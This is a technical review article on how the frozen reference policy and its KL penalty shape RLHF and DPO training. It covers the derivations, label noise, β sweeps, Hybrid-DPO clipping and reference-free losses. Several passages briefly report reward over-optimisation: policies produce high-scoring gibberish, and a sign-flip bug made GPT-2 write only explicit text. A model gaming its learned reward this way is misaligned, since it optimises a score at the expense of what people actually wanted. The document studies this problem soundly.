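# The reference policy in preference optimisation: regularisation, label noise and the cost of safety training

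## Preference data, the reference policy and the penalty for leaving it

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes answers of that kind more probable. Most methods keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, called the reference policy, and penalise the model for moving away from it. Choosing the strength of the penalty is a practical problem for anyone who trains an assistant, because a stronger penalty limits improvement as well as damage.

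### From text prediction to preference pairs

Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π(y|x), the probability of answer y given prompt x.

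In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model has learned a great deal but has no particular tendency to be useful. It may follow a question with an answer, or with five more questions, as on an exam sheet. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers written by people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, as a step in producing the InstructGPT models.

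*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes the limits of imitation learning for summarising Reddit posts. The training objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and an odd choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the poor ones. When the model writes on its own, it continues from its own earlier words, which can lead to situations the demonstrations never covered.

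Comparisons avoid part of this problem, since a person can often recognise the better of two summaries without being able to write either. They also proved easier to work with than scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, but found that two good labellers used the scale differently and that ratings drifted as people got used to the model's output. A preference pair needs no scale. It consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w and l stand for "winning" and "losing").

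Ouyang and colleagues used such judgements in two further steps. Labellers ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. Reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts then tuned the SFT model to produce high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

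### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into scores, most of these methods rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a reward r(x, y), a number for its quality, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

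The function σ maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting a reward model means choosing r to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the data. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predictions stay the same. Direct preference optimisation depends on this property.

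Real preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model only roughly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that preferences can be cyclic, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different quality decides each comparison. Annotators also differ from one another, so no single reward function describes them all. Even careful people often disagree. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four texts, a task on which random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and agreement involving the hired labellers was between 38% and 46%. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers much more closely and compared only two summaries at a time, but their researchers still agreed with each other on just 73% of pairs. Some apparent label error is therefore real disagreement, which better supervision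 of labellers will not remove.

### The penalty and the policy it favours

Given a reward model, one could simply train the policy to maximise its score. But the score rests on a limited number of judgements about a limited range of answers, and nobody can vouch for it elsewhere. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for distance from the reference policy π_ref:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

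Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The weight β is always positive, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which one can estimate by averaging log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over answers sampled from the policy being trained. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

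Because the penalty is an average over the policy's own answers, it falls more heavily on new behaviour than on the loss of old behaviour. Suppose the policy drops an answer that the reference gave half the time and redistributes its probability proportionally among the rest. The penalty is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy instead always gives an answer to which the reference assigned one chance in a billion, the penalty is 20.7 nats. This is a reason to be cautious about crediting the penalty with preserving what a model could do before.

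In practice the reference is almost always the SFT model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this choice keeps the updated policy near its starting point. Staying close to the SFT model also keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, since most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected were between outputs of their SFT models. Training overwrites the policy's initial weights, so the reference has to be a separate frozen copy. At the first step the policy and the copy are identical, so the penalty is zero.

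The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and write out the quantity to maximise as a sum over answers:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, since r equals β log exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

The product in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), makes it one:

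π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy. It gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

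A small case shows how much depends on β. Let the reference give a worse answer with probability 0.8 and a better one with probability 0.2, and let their rewards be 0 and 1. At β = 1 the weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544. They sum to 1.344, so the better answer ends up with 0.544 / 1.344, about 0.40. The same sum for other values of β gives:

| β | Optimal probability of the better answer | KL from the reference (nats) |
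|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

With β at 1, the optimal policy still gives the worse answer more often than the better one. It gives both equally often when β is about 0.72. Whether any of these values is strong or weak depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling both β and the rewards doesn't change the optimal policy.

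If a third answer has a reward of 100, far above the others, but a reference probability of zero, its weight is 0 × exp(100/β), which is zero for every β. The optimal policy never gives this answer, and any policy that did would incur an infinite penalty. Exact zeros are rare in practice because language models normally give every token some probability, but very small probabilities have a similar effect, so an anchored policy mostly reweights what the reference could already produce. For an answer with a reference probability of one in a trillion to become as likely as one that the reference gives almost always, its reward must be higher by about 27.6 times β.

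### Deriving direct preference optimisation

RLHF works towards this optimum by trial: the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy a little at a time. This is costly and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut by running the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

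r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

If we knew the optimal policy, we could read the reward off it, apart from the term with Z. That term is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. In the gap, the two Z terms cancel:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

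Two steps remain. Put this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the policy under training, π, in place of the unknown optimum. Then choose π to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the preference pairs,

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the DPO loss. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling, only the probabilities that two networks assign to answers already in the data. β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) serves as the reward, and researchers call it the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more probable than under the reference, and negative for those it has made less probable. Before the first update it is zero for every answer, so the predicted preference is 50% on every pair.

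The two-answer example confirms the algebra. At β = 1 the optimal policy gives the better answer with probability 0.405 and the worse one with probability 0.595. The implicit rewards are log(0.405/0.2), about 0.70, and log(0.595/0.8), about −0.30. The gap between them is 1, the same as the gap between the original rewards. If labellers prefer the better answer 73% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts for that gap, this policy minimises the DPO loss. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) points out that the implicit reward can rank two answers correctly while the policy still gives the worse one more often. That happens here because the reference policy gave the better answer with probability only 0.2, and training raised it to 0.405.

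DPO is equivalent to the penalised objective at the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi stress that the KL constraint holds there and that nothing enforces it during training. The loss compares probabilities on the answers in the data set, without sampling from the policy or measuring its divergence from the reference. A real training run, with finite data and a fixed number of steps, may stop some way from the optimum. The reference also has to give the answers in the data set enough probability, because the implicit reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and, according to Raheja and Pochhi, poorly calibrated where that probability is small. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model on the preferred answers alone and use it as the reference, so that those answers at least have a reasonable probability under it.

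### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than both DPO and RLHF for language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network on melodies and kept a fixed copy of it. They then used reinforcement learning to make a second network follow rules of music theory, penalising its KL divergence from the copy. Their objective was E[r]/c − KL, which has the same optimum as the one above with c in place of β. They combined data and rules because data alone produced tunes that wandered, and hand-written rules captured only part of what makes a melody good. Previous work had mostly used the pretrained network as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote.

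Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to human judgements and to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. From the reward of each answer they subtracted β times its log-ratio, with the original language model as the reference. For summaries they fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03, depending on the data set. For continuing passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, they instead set a target divergence (10 nats for cheerful text, 6 for descriptive), and a controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered β when it was below. Their paper, published four years before DPO, also gives the formula for the optimal policy. They used it as a benchmark for how close reinforcement learning had come to the best achievable reward at a given divergence.

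"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives several reasons for penalising departure from the reference policy. The penalty encourages varied answers and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the policy produced gibberish that scored well.

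An accident in the same project shows the limits of this protection. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and together the two errors left the pull towards natural language intact. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. While the team slept, the model learned to write only such text, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The KL penalty kept the language natural but did not prevent the explicit content, because the reference policy could already produce it and the reward now favoured it.

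Stiennon and colleagues used the supervised model as the reference for the penalty, and InstructGPT and later DPO adopted this choice. InstructGPT applied the penalty at every token. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says the penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which a model scores higher on the learned reward but does worse on what the reward was meant to measure.

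### What the anchor is supposed to do

Researchers now give three reasons for keeping a policy close to the reference. One is that it protects against a faulty reward, which early experiments partly support. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with penalties of different strengths and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference, human ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgements. The penalty can keep a policy from moving that far if its coefficient, β, is set correctly.

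The penalty for leaving the reference policy is also meant to preserve the model's abilities. Jaques and colleagues originally used such a penalty to keep what their network had learned from data. The evidence from language models was mixed from the start. Ouyang and colleagues saw their models get worse at reading comprehension and translation during RLHF, a loss they called an alignment tax, and they reduced it mainly by mixing pretraining text into the updates.

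The third job, damping errors in the labels, follows more from the formula for the optimum than from any early experiment. Suppose mistaken labels inflate the reward of a bad answer by 1. That error multiplies the answer's odds against its rivals by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, but by only 2.7 at β = 1. A larger β therefore limits the effect of a mistaken label, but it limits the effect of a correct one by the same factor, because the same formula applies to both. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to ordinary DPO, arguing that preference data mix clear failures of safety or fact with debatable matters of style and plain mislabelling, and that a single β treats them all as equally informative.

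## How the reference shapes each update, and how strong it should be

Real training runs stop before reaching the optimal policy, so the reference policy's effect on each update also matters. In DPO, the reference contributes only one number for each preference pair, and that number makes the update on the pair larger or smaller.

### The weight on each pair

Write m for the policy margin, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and m_ref for the reference margin, which is the same difference under the frozen reference. A positive margin means that the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Rearranging the terms of the DPO loss gives

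loss = −log σ( β(m − m_ref) )

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so by the chain rule the gradient for one pair is

∇loss = −β · w · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ], where w = σ( −β(m − m_ref) )

Each update steps against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The bracket depends only on the policy. The reference margin is constant for each pair and appears only in the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, so the reference model doesn't need to stay in memory during training. For its DPO experiments, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computed the reference probabilities of all pairs once, before the first update, and then trained without a second model.

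At the first step the policy and reference margins are equal, so the weight w is 0.5 for every pair. The weight falls towards 0 as the policy margin rises above the reference margin, and climbs towards 1 as it drops below. Suppose β is 1 and the policy margin is −1 on two pairs. On the first, the reference margin is +3, so training has made the model worse and the weight is 0.98. On the second, the reference margin is −3, so training has already made progress and the weight is 0.12. The first pair gets about eight times the weight of the second, even though the policy is equally wrong on both.

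The anchor strength β sets how far a pair's policy margin can grow beyond the reference margin before the pair's weight becomes small. The weight reaches 0.1 when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin by about 2.2/β. This is 2.2 nats at β = 1, 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. β also multiplies the whole gradient, but the usual optimisers, AdamW and RMSprop, largely cancel this constant factor because they divide each step by a running measure of the gradient's size.

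Without a fading weight, training can go badly wrong. The experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* included a baseline that raised the log-probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones with constant weight. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. The paper attributes this to the unconstrained lowering of likelihoods. The log-probability of a rejected answer has no floor, so lowering it further always improves the objective. A weight can also fade without a reference, since setting m_ref to zero gives σ(−βm), which still shrinks as the policy improves. The reference determines the point from which DPO measures progress on each pair.

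### Premature satisfaction

That starting point is poor when the reference favours the rejected answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call such pairs pessimistic and use the second case above as their example. With β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, the weight is σ(−2), or 0.119. The reference gave the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the preferred one, and training has cut that to 2.7 times. The policy still favours the rejected answer, but the update that would correct this has lost most of its strength. They call this premature satisfaction. The model generates text from its own probabilities, without the reference, so an improvement relative to the reference may never show in what users read.

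Whether the early fade is a fault depends on how much one trusts the label. A result in Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, makes this precise. If a share α of people prefer y_w, the policy that perfectly optimises the DPO or RLHF objective satisfies

π_opt(y_w|x) / π_opt(y_l|x) = [ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

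The optimal policy margin is m_ref + (1/β) · log( α / (1 − α) ). For the pair in the example, a policy margin of −1 is optimal if 88% of people agree with the label, and the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly only if more than 95% do. At β = 0.1, that threshold falls to 57%. The fade is therefore optimal under the penalised objective when opinion is divided and the anchor is strong, but it is premature if the label is close to certain or the aim is to rank answers correctly. Most data sets don't show how divided opinion is on a given pair, because they record one judgement or only the majority's choice.

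### How often the reference is wrong

Premature satisfaction matters in practice because references favour the rejected answer on about half of all pairs. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which a model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Pretrained and SFT models scored poorly on nearly all the common preference data sets they tried. Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers barely helped, which is unsurprising, since imitating those answers doesn't teach a model which of two answers is worse. Liu and colleagues found that two SFT models ranked 43.5% and 43.9% of validation pairs correctly on UltraFeedback, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. UltraFeedback is a widely used set of about 64,000 prompts with answers scored by GPT-4.

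Part of the shortfall comes from length. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, and the preferred answer is usually the longer of the two. Chen and colleagues tested four well-known preference-tuned models on another data set, AlpacaFarm. The models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by total probability. Dividing the log-probabilities by length raised this to 53% or 54%, which is still only slightly better than chance. The researchers calculate that if the same models had reached the theoretical optimum for their objectives, their accuracy by total probability would have been at least 67%, and at least 90% for three of them, over the range of β they considered.

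Their explanation is that DPO can steadily reduce its loss without correcting the ranking. Setting m = 0 in the loss shows that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(−β · m_ref). The loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1 and a reference margin of −3, it has to fall to 0.55, which is easy. With a reference margin of −30, it has to fall to 0.05. Long answers tend to have large margins, and the hardest pairs to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones.

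Chen and colleagues then trained three models of different sizes on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and tracked how they ranked individual pairs. In the run they describe in most detail, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because the margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. The ranking improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

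### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues propose Hybrid-DPO, a one-line change that replaces m_ref in the loss with max(0, m_ref). If the reference favours the preferred answer, the loss is unchanged. If it favours the rejected one, the term becomes zero, as if the reference were neutral, and the weight becomes σ(−βm). In the example this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73, and the weight stays above one half until the policy ranks the pair correctly.

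The size of the effect depends on β. Their controlled comparison used a β of 0.01, at which margins of −3 and −1 give almost the same weight under DPO (0.495) and Hybrid-DPO (0.502). The margins would have to be −300 and −100 to reproduce the weights in the example. Clipping still matters for some pairs, because log-probabilities summed over several hundred tokens can differ by tens of nats or more. At the start of training, a pair with both margins at −50 has a weight of 0.50 under DPO and 0.62 under Hybrid-DPO.

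For the comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on example conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback. Both methods started from the same model and used the same reference, learning rate and β. With clipping, the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the clipped model's answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. Training took almost the same time. Ordinary DPO with an added imitation loss on the preferred answers, a more familiar remedy, reached a ranking accuracy of only 56.3%.

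For their main results, Yuan and colleagues made two further changes. They used a reference model of the same architecture that had already been trained with SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference. They also subtracted a fixed margin of 10 nats from every pair, a "home advantage" that the preferred answer must overcome. They tested this full version on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with its own. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for GPT-4's bias towards long answers. Across four starting models, the full version beat DPO by 3.8 to 10.4 points and SimPO by 0.5 to 5.5 points. It also led on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, and in smaller tests with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, a Qwen model and a different preference data set.

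The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, is a flattering way to put this. A rise from 7.9 to 13.9 on Arena-Hard counts as 76%. It also credits clipping with the effect of all three changes. The ablations, which remove the changes one at a time, separate them for Llama-3-8B:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Average change from full version, both starting models (points) |
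|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hybrid-DPO | 34.7 | 33.6 | – |
| Without the added margin | 33.2 | 32.5 | −1.5 |
| Without the better reference | 29.3 | 27.1 | −4.1 |
| Clipping only | 28.8 | 28.5 | −4.2 |
| Standard DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | −8.9 |

The first two columns of scores are for the model that the researchers fine-tuned. The last column also includes Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Of the average gain of 8.9 points over DPO, clipping alone accounts for 4.7 and the two additions for the other 4.2. Nearly all of those 4.2 points depend on the better reference, because the added margin is worth 1.5 points with it and only 0.1 without it. With clipping only, the length-controlled score is 28.8, below the 30.7 that SimPO reached from the same starting model. The ablation has no row for standard DPO with the better reference, so it does not show how much DPO would have gained from that change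 alone.

Clipping also removes the reference's influence on many pairs. Even with the SimPO-trained reference, about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had a negative reference margin, and on those pairs Hybrid-DPO is a reference-free loss. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the reference disagrees with a label because the label is wrong, clipping pushes the model harder towards the mistake. The gains were also mostly in chat. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the full version scored below standard DPO for three of the four starting models, by 5 points in the worst case.

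### A sweep of anchor strengths

When the reference holds the policy back, a simpler response is to lower β for every pair. Liu and colleagues ran an early controlled test of this in 2024. They used UltraFeedback to train two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other (Tulu 2) on Llama 2, each with five values of β. Each run lasted up to three epochs (passes through the data), and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score and the policy's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

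| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Both models did best when β, which sets how strongly the reference constrains training, was five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that the developers of the two model families had used. Performance dropped steeply when β was too low. At β = 0.01 the Mistral model was at its peak, but Tulu 2 scored lower than before preference training, and at 0.005 Tulu 2 no longer produced usable text. Tuning β on the Mistral model and reusing that value for Tulu 2 would therefore have made Tulu 2 worse.

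The exact location of the peak is less certain than the general shape. The Mistral score dips at 0.05 before rising again, and the gap between 0.02 and 0.01 is only 0.19 points. In a replication, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also scored best at 0.02, but its scores at settings from 0.1 down to 0.005 ranged from 4.75 to 5.89 in no regular order. The untrained model scored 4.82, and the trained model degenerated only at 0.001. The evidence comes from one preference data set and one automatically judged benchmark, with models of at most 7 billion parameters.

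The ranking columns show that the implicit reward, which measures each answer against the reference, ranked between 72% and 78% of pairs correctly at every β, so all the runs learned the preferences about equally well. They differed in how much that learning changed the policy's own rankings. The policy margin is the reference margin plus what training adds, and when β is large, the weight on a pair shrinks before training can add enough to overcome a negative reference margin.

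However, higher ranking accuracy did not mean better answers. Both models ranked pairs most accurately at β = 0.005, where one model's answers had got worse and the other model had collapsed. Chen and colleagues saw the same divergence within a single run. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, the rate at which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers. Once the weights had moved far enough from their starting point, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and the loss on test data kept improving. Ranking accuracy is measured on answers already in the data set, and a model can learn to order those while getting worse at writing its own. This is evidence against treating correct ranking as the goal, which is part of the case for clipping.

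### What happens to single tokens

To find the cause of the collapse, Liu and colleagues compared each token's average log-probability under the trained Mistral model with that under the reference. Most tokens' log-probabilities had changed a little, usually downwards, but a small group's had changed a great deal. This group was larger when β was smaller. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its answer, had the largest drop, so models trained with a small β wrote longer answers. At β = 0.01 the average length was 359, compared with 205 before preference training.

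Some of the shifts were extreme. A difference of −10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. DPO permits this because its loss depends only on each answer's total log-ratio, which is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. In an answer of 300 tokens, a change of −10 on one token leaves the loss unchanged if each of the others gains about 0.033.

Even an exact KL penalty would offer weak protection here, because it increases only slightly when the policy stops doing something the reference often did, such as ending an answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that these extreme shifts partly explain why DPO is so sensitive to β. This is plausible, but their evidence is that the two appear together. They did not test whether limiting the shift on single tokens would have prevented the collapse.

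### Why values of β do not transfer

A reader who compares recipes will find β at 0.01 in one and at 10 in another, and may conclude that the second anchor is a thousand times stronger. Usually the two numbers belong to different losses. The original DPO loss sums log-ratios over all the tokens of an answer. A common variant divides each answer's log-ratio by its length first:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − (β/|y_l|) · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

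Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. If both answers have n tokens, this is the original loss with β/n in place of β. A length-normalised β of 5 then corresponds to an ordinary β of 0.1 for answers of 50 tokens, 0.014 for answers of 350 and 0.0005 for answers of 10,000. There is no single conversion factor, because data sets mix lengths and the two answers in a pair are rarely the same length. The variant instead fixes the allowance per token. At β = 5, the weight is 0.1 when the average log-ratio per token is 0.44 nats higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, whatever their lengths.

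Researchers search higher values of β for length-normalised losses than for standard ones. Yuan and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.1 for standard losses, and 2 and 10 for length-normalised ones. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searches between 0.01 and 0.3 for DPO, depending on the model, and between 0.3 and 3 for SimPO and a normalised version of DPO.

Even within a single loss, β is only part of what keeps the policy near the reference. It determines where the weights fade, while the learning rate, the number of updates and the choice of checkpoint determine whether training reaches that point. A short run with a small learning rate stays near the reference at almost any β. A fair comparison of anchor strengths would therefore vary these settings too. For example, the sensitivity tests in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cover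 three learning rates and two training lengths for each of two DPO variants.

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that stopping early can substitute for a strong anchor. The researchers trained on groups of good and bad answers instead of single pairs, using a length-normalised loss, a fixed learning rate and values of β from 2 to 15. They evaluated the model on mathematics problems every 100 steps. For an Olmo 3 model (one of the Allen Institute for AI's open language models), the best checkpoints were nearly equal across β, but by the final checkpoint the runs with a small β had got worse. Most runs also included an imitation term on the good answers, and when the researchers removed it, training at β = 2 collapsed. In this setting, a weak anchor did little harm as long as the checkpoint was chosen by validation score and another term kept the good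 answers probable.

The best β also depends on the reference. When Liu and colleagues replaced the SFT reference with a stronger, compatible model, the best β rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1.

### What current recipes use

*Direct Preference Optimization* set the convention in 2023 with a β of 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Research papers often still use a β of 0.1. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses it in all its experiments, although Liu and colleagues had already found in a sweep that smaller values worked better. This is not a serious problem for a study that compares data sets, since every run uses the same β, but the results may understate how well DPO can perform on the data.

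The Olmo developers have moved to the length-normalised loss. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a β of 5 and learning rates between 7 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a later model in the family trained with the same loss and β, in one pass through about 260,000 pairs. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* also treats the normalised loss with β = 5 as the standard Olmo setting.

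| Source | Log-ratios | β | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | summed | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| Yuan and colleagues | summed | 0.01 or 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| *Olmo 3* | divided by length | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| *Olmo Hybrid* | divided by length | 5 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

For answers of about 350 tokens, the Olmo setting corresponds to an ordinary β of 0.014, within the range where Liu and colleagues found their best scores. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the models, data and training lengths all differ.

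The Olmo 3 team focused its tuning on the learning rate and the size of the data set rather than on β. It trained for one epoch and chose between candidates by benchmark scores and by reading the models' answers. The report stresses that stopping early is important for good results. This fits what Leng and colleagues observed. If training ends before the policy has moved too far from the reference, the exact value of β matters less.

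The pairs also differed from those in the earlier sweep. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, the team took each preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. Imitating the larger model's answers had made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the contrast between the two improved it on many benchmarks. Olmo 3's reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. For a 10,000-token answer, β = 5 is equivalent to 0.0005 in the summed loss, a tenth of the value at which Tulu 2 collapsed, although it allows the same drift from the reference per token as for a short answer.

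## Training with no reference, a better one or a moving one

The usual reference ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one on about half of all pairs, so some researchers have removed it from the loss. Others keep the DPO loss but replace the reference with a stronger model or with recent copies of the policy.

### Losses without a reference

The main argument for removing the reference is that DPO scores answers relative to it, while the model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, checked how often the two rank answers differently. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the model gave the rejected answer the higher average log-probability per token.

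Saving time and memory is a less important reason to train without a reference. SimPO ran about 20% faster than an ordinary DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per processor. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that computing the reference probabilities in advance removes the memory difference.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) minimises

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

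where γ is a positive constant, the target margin. In DPO the reference has the effect of subtracting β · m_ref inside the σ, a different amount for each pair. SimPO subtracts the same γ from every pair. For a Mistral model, Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 1.6. If both answers have the same average log-probability per token, the weight on the pair is 0.83. It falls to 0.5 when the preferred answer is ahead by 0.8 nats per token.

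Length normalisation replaces another effect of the reference, which is to correct for answer length. In DPO, the low total probability of a long answer largely cancels, because the reference also gives that answer a low probability. With total log-probabilities and no reference, a long preferred answer starts with a much lower score than a short rejected one, and training has to inflate the probability of long text to close the gap. When Meng and colleagues removed the normalisation, the Mistral model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's 15.1, and the model produced long, repetitive answers. Setting γ to zero instead reduced the score only to 16.8.

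Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merged preference training with supervised fine-tuning. They had fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on preferred answers alone and found that the log-probability of the rejected answers rose as well. Imitation teaches a model the general form of a dialogue, which good and bad answers share. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) therefore adds a penalty for the rejected answer to the imitation loss:

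loss = −log P(y_w|x) − λ · log σ( log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x) ), where odds = P / (1 − P)

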